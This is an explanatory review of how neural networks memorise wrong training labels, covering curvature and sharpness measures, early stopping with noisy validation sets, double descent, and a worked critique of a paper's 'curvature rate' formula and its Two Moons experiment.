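# Late-stage sharpening: rising curvature as a sign that a neural network is memorising wrong labels

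## Wrong labels, overfitting and curvature: the terms

Late-stage sharpening is a rise in the curvature of what a neural network has learned that continues after the network has stopped improving on new data. It matters most when some training labels are wrong, because networks can memorise wrong labels and continued sharpening may be a sign of this. The usual way to detect the problem is to test the network on held-out data, but holding data out leaves less for training, and the held-out labels may be wrong too.

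### Training, testing and stopping

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable weights that takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a probability for each possible class. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the class that a person or a procedure has assigned to it. A loss function measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training loss is the average loss over the training set. Training lowers it in small steps, each moving the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

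A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will do well on new inputs, which is what matters. Researchers estimate the error on new inputs with a test set that they keep out of training. The test error is the share of test examples that the network classifies wrongly. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) point out in their textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* that neural networks are flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, so a low training error guarantees neither a low test error nor a high one.

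Label noise means wrong labels in the training set, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. Wrong labels come from crowd workers, web scraping and mistakes by experts. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) shows eight images from a scraped collection of chihuahuas, four of which are muffins. A classifier that identifies all eight images correctly scores 50% against those labels.

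Experimenters mostly corrupt a clean dataset themselves, so that they know which labels are wrong. Symmetric noise replaces a label with one drawn evenly from the other classes, pair-flip noise always changes a given class to the same other class, and human noise comes from real annotators. Published noise rates need careful reading because names like "uniform" can refer to two procedures, which Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) distinguish in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. One excludes the true label from the possible replacements and the other doesn't. When the true label is included, relabelling half of a ten-class dataset makes only about 45% of the labels wrong, and relabelling half of a two-class dataset makes only 25% wrong.

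The standard defence is early stopping. The trainer holds out a validation set, measures the error on it after every epoch, and stops training once the error has failed to improve for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience. A separate test set then gives the final error estimate, because the validation set has already influenced when training stopped.

Wrong labels make early stopping with a validation set awkward in two ways. Every example in the validation set is one fewer to train on, but Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) note in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* that too small a set leads to the wrong stopping point. Someone must also check the validation labels by hand, or the trainer must judge the network against answers that are partly wrong.

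How bad is a noisy validation set? For symmetric noise there is an exact answer. With c classes and noise rate η, Toner and Storkey give

noisy error = η + (1 − cη/(c − 1)) × clean error.

With ten classes and 36% noise, the factor in brackets is 0.6, so a clean error of 5% shows up as 39% and a clean error of 10% as 42%. These errors are much higher than the clean ones, but the lowest point of the curve is in the same place. With two classes and 30% noise, the factor drops to 0.4, so a five-point rise in clean error shows up as a two-point rise. That is about the size of the chance error on an estimate from 500 examples, though comparing epochs on the same examples cancels part of it.

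Toner and Storkey tested using noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training, across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. This matched stopping on clean labels in 93% of the settings, including some with pair-flip-like noise, which their theory had not led them to expect. But on decision trees (a different kind of classifier) with 42% pair-flip noise, it chose a model 18 points less accurate than the best one. It also fails when the noise is so heavy that the most common label for some kind of input is wrong, and it is impractical when data are scarce. Since a noisy validation set does quite well where noisy data are plentiful, the case for a warning signal that needs no held-out data rests on small datasets and unusual noise.

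### Memorisation and overfitting come apart

Memorisation here means that the network predicts the wrong label given to a training example. Baygorrea and Gomes measure this with two fractions of the wrongly labelled training examples. The memorised fraction is the share for which the network predicts the given label, and the retained fraction is the share for which it still predicts the true one. If 1,000 examples carry wrong labels, and the network predicts the given label for 200, the true label for 700 and some third class for the remaining 100, the fractions are 0.2 and 0.7. A poor network will predict a few of the given labels by chance, so the memorised fraction has a chance level above zero.

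The term overfitting has been used more loosely. Zhang and colleagues use it for a large gap between training error and held-out error. For deciding when to stop training, a narrower definition is more useful, in which further training improves the fit to the training set but worsens predictions on new data. Memorisation and overfitting often begin together, and people tend to expect this because networks usually learn the clean labels first.

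Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found a clear case of networks memorising wrong labels without overfitting. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The training set held 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs, all correctly labelled, plus 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small or shallow networks overfitted in the usual way, as their error on 2,000 new cat and dog images fell and then rose as they fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every automobile, and that error barely rose over 1,500 epochs.

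An automobile has no correct label in a cat-and-dog task, so this is arguably not quite label noise. The two researchers also ran the experiment with random labels on actual cats and dogs, where about half the random labels were correct by chance. The deeper networks, at the two larger sizes, again did best after memorising everything, although some then lost a visible amount of accuracy.

Language-like tasks show something similar. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had answers with every digit wrong. Judged by the first digit of each answer, the network ended up near-perfect on the true sums, on the false sums as given, and on new sums. Du and colleagues deliberately chose low noise rates and expect performance to collapse at higher ones.

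The literature often uses "benign overfitting" for a model that fits noisy training data perfectly, including the wrong labels, and still does well on unseen data. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) gives this definition. The name is unfortunate, because such a model has not overfitted in the narrower sense, where fitting the training data too closely harms performance on unseen data.

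A model can also overfit when no labels are wrong. If a polynomial is fitted to a handful of points, raising its degree can only lower the training error, and with enough terms the curve passes through every point, but between the points it may swing far from the truth. Neural networks can overfit in a milder way. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that modern networks trained on standard datasets without label noise show no fall in overall test accuracy as training goes on, but they start to get wrong some regions of the test data that they previously got right. One survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), treats memorisation as necessary for overfitting, which can hold only if memorisation includes learning correctly labelled examples by heart.

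Detecting memorisation is therefore different from detecting overfitting. A perfect memorisation detector would have triggered for the large cat-and-dog networks, and stopping training then would have missed the lowest test error.

### Curvature in the weights and curvature around an input

Curvature is how fast a slope changes. For a function of one variable it is the second derivative, so the parabola ½ax² has curvature a everywhere. A network's loss depends on both the weights and the input, so it has a curvature with respect to each.

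Near a minimum, a plot of the training loss against a single weight, with the others fixed, looks like a valley. If the curvature is 1, moving the weight by 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.005. If the curvature is 20, the same move raises it by 0.1. A real network has many weights, and the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. Sharpness is the largest of these eigenvalues, so a bowl with curvature 20 in one principal direction and 1 in the other has sharpness 20. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use the word strictly in this sense and don't claim that sharpness is related to performance on new data. Computing it requires the training set and its labels, right or wrong, but no held-out data.

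Curvature can also be measured as the input varies, with the weights held fixed. If the inputs lie along a line, the network's output is a smooth curve above it. Suppose one training point labelled B sits in the middle of a long stretch of class A. To fit that point without changing the output at its neighbours, the curve has to rise and fall steeply. A bell-shaped spike of height 1 and width s has curvature of magnitude 1/s² at its tip, which is 100 for a width of 0.1 and 10,000 for a width of 0.01.

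A narrower spike affects fewer new inputs, so high curvature and harmless memorisation can go together, and in some settings they must. *Mind the spikes* (2023) proves that in regression (predicting numbers) with a fixed number of input variables, a model can fit noisy data harmlessly if and only if its derivatives are large enough.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure input curvature, the curvature of the loss around one training example. They take the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input and sum the squares of its eigenvalues, so that upward and downward bending both count. They estimate this sum by nudging the input in random directions and recording how much the gradient changes, then average over the epochs of training. This too needs only the training examples and their given labels. Mislabelled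 images tend to have high input curvature.

### One wrong label, from rejection to memorisation

With two classes, a single number z describes the network's prediction for an example. This number is the margin in favour of the example's assigned label, positive if the network predicts that label and negative if it predicts the other. The network gives the assigned label probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p = log(1 + e^(−z)).

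The first derivative, or slope, is −(1 − p). The derivative of p is p(1 − p), so the second derivative, or curvature, is also p(1 − p).

| Margin z | Probability p of the given label | Loss | Slope | Curvature p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | −0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 | 0.105 |
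| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 0.007 |

A training set might contain a picture of a cat labelled "dog". Once the network has learned what cats look like, it gives this label a low probability, with z near −5. As it starts to fit the wrong label, z rises through 0, where the prediction flips to "dog", and ends near 5. The curvature rises from 0.007 to a peak of 0.25 at z = 0, the moment of memorisation, then falls back to 0.007.

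This curvature pattern is an ambiguous sign of memorisation. The curvature is the same at z = −5 and z = 5, so a low value can mean that the network has either firmly rejected a label or fully memorised it. An untrained network is undecided about every example, so all examples, including correctly labelled ones, start near z = 0. A correctly labelled but difficult example may also stay near zero and cross it late, producing the same hump.

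Averaging over a dataset also makes the peak in curvature smaller. If 30 of 1,000 examples have logits crossing zero at the same time and the rest have logits of −5 or 5, the average curvature is about 0.014, compared with 0.007 when none are crossing. If the wrongly labelled examples cross one by one over many epochs, the peak is lower and wider. With more than two classes, the curvature is a matrix with p(1 − p) for each class on its diagonal, and it also shrinks towards zero as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

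All of this concerns curvature in the output. For the weights, calculus splits the Hessian of one example's loss into two parts:

p(1 − p) × (gradient of the output, times its own transpose) + slope × (Hessian of the output).

Cohen and colleagues find that the first part usually dominates. When it does, the sharpness for a single example is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the output's gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights. Between z = 0 and z = 5 the factor p(1 − p) falls about 38-fold. The gradient's length must grow a little more than sixfold to offset that fall, and if it grows further, sharpness rises. When Cohen and colleagues trained a network to separate airplanes from automobiles, the gradient part kept growing to the end, but the margins grew too, and sharpness dropped in the last stretch. With squared-error loss the factor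 in front is constant, so nothing brings the curvature back down. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the loss as well as on the labels.

The usual approximation, which neglects the second part, is least reliable for wrong labels that the network firmly rejects. For such a label, the second part is weighted by the slope, which is 0.993 in size, and the first part by p(1 − p), which is 0.007, so the second part's weight is about 150 times larger.

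Sharpness also depends on which weights the network uses to compute a given function. Let the output be a × b × x, with weights a and b and input x = 1. The squared length of the gradient with respect to the weights is a² + b². This is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both networks compute the same function. Input curvature avoids this problem because it depends only on the function, but it splits into the same two parts, with the input in place of the weights, so it can rise and fall for the same reasons.

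In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) reports that, on data with wrong labels, a curvature measure taken at test inputs kept rising after test error had levelled off. Poschl interprets this rise as the signature of overfitting. Without held-out data, such a curve could show that a network has begun to fit wrong labels only if it changed when memorisation started and stayed flat in ordinary runs with correct labels.

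## When a network begins to fit wrong labels

To test whether a curvature signal changes when memorisation starts, researchers need a separate way to time memorisation. If they corrupted the labels themselves, they can measure memorisation directly.

### Why the true pattern usually comes first

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks can fit a training set whose labels are random, and that the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting don't prevent it. This raised the question of why networks trained on partly wrong labels learn anything useful. The same year, Arpit and colleagues compared training on real data with training on noise and observed that networks learn simple patterns first, but had no rigorous explanation for this.

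In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) saw the same order in three image classifiers. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with half the labels shuffled. Before fitting the shuffled labels, the networks classified many of those images correctly, although training pushed them towards the wrong class. Once they began to fit these labels, they did so quickly.

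Their explanation is that wrong labels contribute little to the gradient early in training. Images of cats share features, so their gradients add up. Images wrongly labelled "cat" have little in common, so their gradients mostly cancel. Stephenson and colleagues also found that memorisation happened mostly in the last layers, and that resetting those layers to their weights from an earlier epoch could restore performance on new data.

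In 2020 Sheng Liu and colleagues explained why the early phase ends. Correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient at first, but their share shrinks as the network fits them, until wrongly labelled examples dominate instead. This happens because the slope of the loss for a two-class example has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the assigned label.

Suppose a training set has 800 correct labels and 200 wrong ones. When the network gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every example, the correct labels pull with a total strength of 800 × 0.5 = 400 and the wrong ones with 200 × 0.5 = 100. When it gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on every example, the correct labels pull with 800 × 0.2 = 160 and the wrong ones with 200 × 0.8 = 160, so the pulls cancel for features that a whole class shares. The training loss can then fall further only if the network memorises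 the wrongly labelled examples by treating them differently from their neighbours.

### Timing memorisation on handwritten digits

Baygorrea and Gomes measured the order of events epoch by epoch. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 weights for 200 epochs on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Most of the 89 runs in the main experiment used symmetric label noise at rates from 0 to 100%, with ten random seeds at each rate.

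They tracked the memorised and retained fractions, and corrected the memorised fraction for chance. To find the chance level, they took each wrongly labelled image and asked how often the network gives that same wrong answer to all training images of the same true class. The average over the wrongly labelled images is the chance level. The corrected fraction is

(memorised fraction − chance level) / (1 − chance level).

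The correction matters most for pair-flip noise. With 40% of labels flipped, the uncorrected memorised fraction was 0.21 after one epoch, but the chance level was 0.19 because the network was confusing each digit with the next one whether or not an image was mislabelled. The corrected fraction was about 0.02. The correction moves the point at which memorisation passes 10% from about epoch 2 to about epoch 7.

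For symmetric noise at rates up to 80%, the chance level was at most about 0.02, and the uncorrected fraction gives a reliable starting time. The epochs in the table are averages over ten runs.

| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | 10% memorised | 50% memorised | 90% memorised | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
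| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network predicted the true digit for 96% of the wrongly labelled images at 20% noise, and for 83% at 80% noise. It had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels by then, but 96 to 98% by epoch 200.

At 20% noise, the network was most accurate on new images at about epoch 6, five epochs before it had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels. A detector that waits for clear memorisation will therefore miss the best time to stop training on this task, though stopping a few epochs late loses far less accuracy than training to the end.

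The same order held on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and with a different training method, but all the experiments used one kind of small network with artificial label noise. Computing the memorised fraction also requires the true labels of the training images, so it can show when events happen in an experiment but can't serve as a warning in practice.

### A warning signal from the network's predictions

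Baygorrea and Gomes also tested a signal called statistical complexity, which needs no held-out data or labels. It depends only on the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. For each training image, it is the product of two numbers. The first is the entropy of the probabilities, which is 1 when they are all equal and 0 when one class has all the probability. The second is their squared distance from equality, scaled to be 0 when they are all equal and 1 when one class has all the probability. The product is therefore zero at both extremes. With ten classes, it peaks at about 0.25, when the top class has a probability of about 0.76.

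It, like the curvature p(1 − p) of the cross-entropy loss, is close to zero for any confident prediction, right or wrong. The hope was that its average over the training set would peak at a useful time to stop training.

It did so only when at most 40% of the labels were wrong. The next table shows when the average complexity peaked and how much test accuracy a trainer would lose by stopping there instead of at the best epoch. It also shows the test accuracy lost by stopping when accuracy was highest on 1,000 held-out images with noisy labels. The third column is the complexity of an ideal network that has learned the digits perfectly and memorised nothing.

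| Noise rate | Epoch of complexity peak | Complexity without memorising | Points lost by stopping at the peak | Points lost with noisy held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 3.7 | 0.247 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 5.7 | 0.208 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 19.8 | 0.096 | 31.0 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 31.8 | 0.012 | 60.0 | 2.0 |

The third column helps to explain the failure. With symmetric noise, the best prediction for an image gives the true class a probability of one minus the noise rate and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. At 20% noise the true digit gets 0.8, so a network comes close to maximum complexity just by learning the digits. At 80% noise the true digit gets 0.2 and each other digit gets 0.089, so the complexity of the best prediction is close to zero. The network can then reach high complexity only by memorising, which makes it more confident than the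 pattern justifies. The peak therefore comes in the middle of memorisation, long after the best epoch.

The measurements fit this account. At noise rates of 40% and above, the peak came when the network's average confidence in its top class was about 0.6, regardless of how much it had memorised. Baygorrea and Gomes are cautious about this result because confidence and memorisation rise together at high noise, and their design can't separate the two.

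They studied pair-flip noise in 60 further runs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which they planned after seeing the main results. The complexity peaked in the first epoch or two at every pair-flip rate, too early to give any information about memorisation. Stopping there lost 4 to 5 points of accuracy on average, compared with 0.7 to 2.0 when using noisy held-out labels to decide when to stop. Label Wave, a stopping rule based on how many training predictions change between epochs, also did better than the complexity peak under pair-flip noise and at high symmetric noise.

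Baygorrea and Gomes wrote down ten hypotheses before the main runs. Five held, four failed and one could not be tested. In one that held, stopping at the complexity peak did 16 points better on average than training to the end or waiting for the training loss to level off, but those are weak baselines that each lose between 12 and 66 points.

The failures say more about what such a signal can do:

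- **Marking the memorisation phase.** They expected two measures of how unevenly the network treats different images to peak between 10% and 90% memorisation. One did so in all 40 runs, but that window could be as long as 72 epochs. The other did so in only 55% of runs.
- **Finding individual wrong labels.** They expected an image's complexity to identify wrong labels about as well as established scores. The test was how often a wrongly labelled image scores higher than a correctly labelled one, where 0.5 is guessing. Complexity over the first 50 epochs scored 0.71 at 20% noise and 0.40 at 80%, so at high noise it was worse than guessing. The ordinary loss on the given label scored at least 0.98 over the first ten epochs.
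- **A stable peak.** They expected the timing of the peak to survive a rescaling of the network's outputs. Rescaling makes every probability sharper or softer but leaves the predicted classes unchanged, and so leaves memorisation unchanged too. The peak nevertheless moved, typically by between 1 and 21.5 epochs depending on the noise rate and the rescaling.
- **Stable paths across runs.** They expected plots of average entropy against average distance from equality to look alike for runs at the same noise rate. Runs at the same rate differed more than some noise rates did from each other.

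The main runs could not test the hypothesis that complexity would stop distinguishing noisy runs from clean ones after the network had fitted every label, because none of the main runs with wrong labels got that far. In later runs with a different optimiser, the networks fitted every label, and complexity still separated the two groups.

The rescaling result is also a reason to be cautious about curvature, because the curvature p(1 − p) depends on how sharp the probabilities are. A change in confidence can therefore move the curvature's peak even if the network memorises nothing new.

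### When wrong labels come first

The usual order depends on the true pattern being easy to find. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, studied a task where the pattern is hard to find, addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, replaced some answers with random wrong ones, and used the whole training set for every update.

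In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones. This happened with every optimiser tested, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Wider networks memorised all the labels sooner.

A plausible reason correct answers had no head start is that they look arbitrary to a network that has not found the rule, so it has to memorise them one by one as well. This doesn't explain why the wrong answers were ahead. Liu and Lu point to the gradient. They measured how much each update lowered the loss per example, and found that at first the loss fell more for wrong answers than for correct ones.

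This is more a measurement than an explanation. The gradients of the two groups partly opposed each other. Because there were fewer wrongly labelled examples to share that conflict, it would by itself have slowed the fitting of wrong labels more. The gradients from those examples must therefore have been strong enough to outweigh the conflict, but the argument doesn't establish why.

Liu and Lu then looked for the same effect on MNIST, again updating on the whole training set at once. After one epoch, with 5% of labels wrong, the network predicted the given label for 10.9% of the wrongly labelled images and 2.9% of the correctly labelled ones. By the second epoch the order had reversed, and the figures were 6.5% and 46.3%. They take the first epoch as evidence that the effect extends beyond arithmetic.

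Chance accounts for nearly all of the MNIST network's apparent fit to wrong labels. A network that gets 2.9% of images right gives a wrong digit for the other 97.1%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, it will match them by accident 97.1 / 9 = 10.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second epoch. At 20% noise the measured figures were 10.75% and 5.71%, and chance predicts 10.8% and 5.8%. The network had therefore memorised almost nothing, and its apparent lead came from being unusually bad at recognising digits after a single update. In the arithmetic task the chance of an accidental match is below 1%, so this objection doesn't affect the main result.

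The arithmetic networks also learned the rule long after they had memorised the training set. This late jump in test accuracy is known as grokking. If training had stopped at the first sign of memorisation, the networks would not have learned to add.

Memorising wrong answers didn't erase the rule the network had learned. Liu and Lu broke each hidden unit's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest. Even with 80% of the training answers wrong, this filtering made the network almost perfect on new sums. In a transformer, a similar filter cut accuracy on the wrong answers from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. The method relies on knowing that the solution to modular addition consists of waves, and more general ways of picking out the useful units recovered much less.

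### Test error that falls twice

Test error can fall, rise and fall again during training, a pattern that Nakkiran and colleagues described in 2019 and that is called epoch-wise double descent. This complicates stopping rules, because the first rise may look like the start of overfitting when the lowest test error is still to come.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% label noise. With clean labels, the test error fell steadily at every network width. A small second descent in test error first appeared at 2.5% noise, but only in networks of standard width or wider. At standard width, training to the end gave the lowest error at noise rates from 2.5% to 5%. At 10%, the error still fell twice, but the first minimum was lower than the second, so stopping early was better.

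They explain this with a linear model. Gradient descent learns some directions in the data quickly and others slowly, and each direction has its own error. In one direction the error after t steps is

u² + s(1 − u)², where u = (1 − γx)^t.

Here γ is the learning rate, x measures how strongly the data vary in that direction, and s is the strength of the noise divided by x. The quantity u is the part not yet learned, which falls from 1 to 0. The first term is the error from what the network has yet to learn, and the second is the error from noise it has fitted.

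Suppose there are two directions, one fast and noisy and the other slow and clean, and the total error starts at 2. If s = 0.5 in the noisy direction, the error there falls from 1 to 0.33 and then rises to 0.5. The total drops to about 1.33, climbs to about 1.5, and finally falls to 0.5 as the network learns the clean direction. If s = 3, the total drops to about 1.75, climbs towards 4 and ends at 3. Training to the end gives the lowest error when the noise is moderate, but stopping at the first minimum is better when the noise is heavy, as in the experiments.

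The model produces the effect because Stephenson and Lee deliberately put the noise only into the fast directions. Two experiments support the general idea. When they removed fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 directions with the most variation, the second descent disappeared and the final accuracy got worse. When they replaced the network's last layer with an approximate formula for its fully trained weights, the error no longer rose and fell, and it was no higher than under ordinary training.

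*Forget Me Not* reports that the first rise in test error coincides with the memorisation of wrong labels. During the second descent, most of the hard training examples that the network is still learning have correct labels. So learning and memorising go on at the same time, and test error rises or falls depending on which has the larger effect.

### Forgetting while overall accuracy holds

A network can also begin to misclassify test examples it once got right while its overall test accuracy holds steady or improves. *Forget Me Not* measures this with the forget fraction, the share of test examples that the network classified correctly at some earlier epoch but gets wrong at the end. If accuracy was 70% at epoch 50 and is 75% at the end, the network may have gained 5 points and lost none, or gained 12 and lost 7. In the second case the forget fraction is 7%, and *Forget Me Not* calls this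 local overfitting. Measuring the forget fraction requires held-out inputs with trustworthy labels.

The forgetting on clean data appeared in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, on three image datasets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, three sizes of the same network had similar accuracy, but the larger ones forgot more. The network had classified many of the forgotten examples correctly for much of training, so their predictions weren't just alternating between right and wrong.

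If networks lose useful knowledge during training, bringing back earlier versions should help. Researchers tested this by combining the final network with versions saved earlier in training, chosen because they were right where the final one was wrong. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the same collection, with clean labels, this raised accuracy from 65.3% to 68.3%. Averaging only the last few epochs gave 65.6%, so most of the gain came from the earlier versions. On clean CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

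With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the gain was much larger, from 59.0% to 67.4%, but averaging only the last few epochs reached 65.2%. Combining several versions of a network tends to cancel their separate errors, so most of the improvement can't count as evidence of lost knowledge.

A signal that tracks the memorisation of wrong labels would miss forgetting on clean data, and so would the overall test error.

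### Separate time scales for learning and overfitting

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) give a theory of why a long flat stretch can separate learning from overfitting. Their network has one hidden layer of m units and outputs the average of the units' responses, each multiplied by an output weight. The task is to predict a number that depends on a single hidden direction in the input, plus random noise. Because the noise is in numerical targets rather than class labels, this setting is only analogous to fitting wrong labels.

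When the output weights start small, training goes through three stages. First the network finds the hidden direction, in a time that doesn't depend on its width m, and training and test error fall together. Then training error falls slowly for a long time while test error stays roughly constant. Finally, after a time proportional to m, the network fits the noise, so training error goes to zero and test error rises. The network also loses the hidden direction it had learned, an effect Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning.

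The delay comes from the output weights. Their average size has to grow to the order of √m for the network to fit pure noise, and gradient descent increases them only slowly. A network whose output weights start at that size has no delay, and it skips some or all of the useful first stage.

Most of this picture comes from an approximate method borrowed from statistical physics, which agreed well with simulations of real two-layer networks. Montanari and Urbani also proved a weaker statement. With probability close to 1, for a network whose output weights start small,

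test error − training error ≤ C(a₀ + a₁t)² / √m.

Here t is the training time, a₀ bounds the initial output weights, and C and a₁ are constants that don't depend on the width. The right-hand side stays small as long as t grows more slowly than m^(1/4). For a network 16 times as wide, the theorem guarantees roughly twice as much safe training time, while the approximate analysis predicts 16 times as much.

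Larger networks therefore start to overfit later in this theory. But the comparison holds the ratio of training examples to weights fixed, so a network twice as wide also gets twice as much data. The result doesn't imply that widening a network on the same dataset postpones overfitting.

The middle stage is the one that matters for late-stage sharpening, because test error is nearly flat while the output weights are already growing towards the size at which the network can fit noise. A measure that follows this growth would rise throughout the plateau, well before test error gets worse.

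## Two Moons with 30% wrong labels: curvature rises while test error stands still

Poschl reports such a rise in a small experiment on Two Moons, a toy problem in which the points of two classes form interlocking crescents in the plane. With 30% of the training labels flipped, test error stopped falling after about 15 epochs, but a measure of curvature kept rising until training ended at epoch 50.

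### The curvature rate

The measure compares the successive derivatives of a function with respect to its input. Poschl defines the curvature rate λ as

λ = limit of (1/n) × log ‖Dⁿf‖ as n grows,

where ‖Dⁿf‖ is the size of the n-th derivative. Nobody can compute infinitely many derivatives of a network, so in practice Poschl plots log ‖Dⁿf‖ against n for n = 1 to 4 and takes the slope of the best straight line.

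For example, each differentiation of the sine wave sin(ωx) multiplies its height by ω, so the slope is log ω. For ω = 5 the slope is 1.61, and each derivative is five times as large as the one before. A slope of zero means that the derivatives stay the same size, and a negative slope means that they shrink.

The rate therefore measures how abruptly a function varies, regardless of the size of the variation. Doubling the height of the wave leaves the rate unchanged, while doubling its frequency adds log 2, about 0.69. Like input curvature, the rate is the same for any weights that compute the same function, but it changes with the units of the input. Halving the unit doubles every coordinate and lowers the rate by 0.69.

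On Two Moons, Poschl differentiated the cross-entropy loss along random input directions at test points near the decision boundary. A point counted as near the boundary if the network's top probability lay between 0.45 and 0.65. With two classes the top probability can't be below 0.5, so the effective range was 0.5 to 0.65.

The choice of label hardly affects the curvature rate. If z is the margin in favour of one class, the losses under the two labels differ by exactly z, so their second and higher derivatives are nearly identical where z changes nearly linearly. When Poschl replaced the true test labels with the network's own predictions, the average rate moved only from 1.636 to 1.643. The curvature rate can therefore be measured on held-out inputs without labels, which are usually easy to get.

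The estimate also barely changed when Poschl narrowed or widened the band or varied the number of directions. But it rose from 1.39 with three derivative orders in the fit to 1.63 with four and 1.82 with five, which suggests a fault in the theory.

### Why the limit is infinite

Poschl states that λ equals −log R for a function with a power series, where R is the radius of convergence, the distance within which the series adds up to the function. This is wrong whenever R is finite. If the series has coefficients aₙ, the n-th derivative at zero is n! × aₙ, so

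(1/n) log |f⁽ⁿ⁾(0)| = (1/n) log n! + (1/n) log |aₙ|.

The second term leads to −log R, but the first grows without limit. For example, the function 1/(1 − x) has R = 1, so the formula gives λ = 0, but its derivatives at zero are 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on. Poschl lists this function as an example with an infinite rate, which contradicts the formula. The paper's value of zero for the bell curve e^(−x²/2) is also wrong, because its even derivatives at zero have sizes 1, 3, 15 and 105, and the ratio between successive ones keeps growing.

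In a numerical check, Poschl fitted slopes up to n = 60 and recovered the radius of convergence of three functions, including 1/(1 − x), to within 1%. The computation must have divided out the factorial somewhere, because the logarithms of the raw derivatives of 1/(1 − x) at zero have a slope of about 3.3, which would put the radius near 0.04 instead of 1. The companion formula for signals with a highest frequency, λ = log of that frequency, is correct.

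Tanh networks belong to the faulty case. *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (2021) states that the power series of tanh converges only for inputs smaller than π/2 in absolute value. The derivatives of tanh at zero of order 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have absolute values 1, 2, 16, 272 and 7,936. *Framing RNN as a kernel method* (2021) gives an upper bound of 4ⁿ × n! on the n-th derivative, which also grows factorially. Except in degenerate cases, every tanh network has an infinite rate under Poschl's definition.

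The slope over four orders is still usable as an empirical statistic. Factorial growth alone would give slopes of 0.90, 1.06 and 1.21 over three, four and five orders, which accounts for most of the drift in the estimates as orders are added. Dividing each derivative by n! would lower every four-order slope by 1.06, so comparisons between epochs or networks would not change, provided that every measurement uses the same orders.

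### Fifty epochs of training

Poschl trained 20 fully connected tanh networks with Adam, each from a different random starting point, and another 20 with an added penalty on the size of the second and third derivatives with respect to the input. Poschl calls this penalty curvature rate regularisation. The paper doesn't give the networks' width or the number of training points.

The two groups looked alike for the first 15 epochs. Test error fell from 36% to 31% in both, then levelled off. The curvature rate kept rising without the penalty but stayed roughly flat with it. The main text and the figure caption give different numbers for the same experiment.

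| | Main text | Figure caption |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without penalty, epoch 15 to 50 | 1.63 to 2.24 (up 37%) | 1.3 to 1.85 (up 42%) |
| Rate with penalty after epoch 15 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Final test error without penalty | 31.89% | 31.0% |
| Final test error with penalty | 32.44% | 31.4% |

The percentages mean little, because the rate is a logarithm and changing the input units would shift its zero. The main text and the caption give different levels for the rate but similar rises, 0.61 and 0.55. In the main text, each derivative goes from 5.1 to 9.4 times the size of the one before, and in the caption from 3.7 to 6.4 times.

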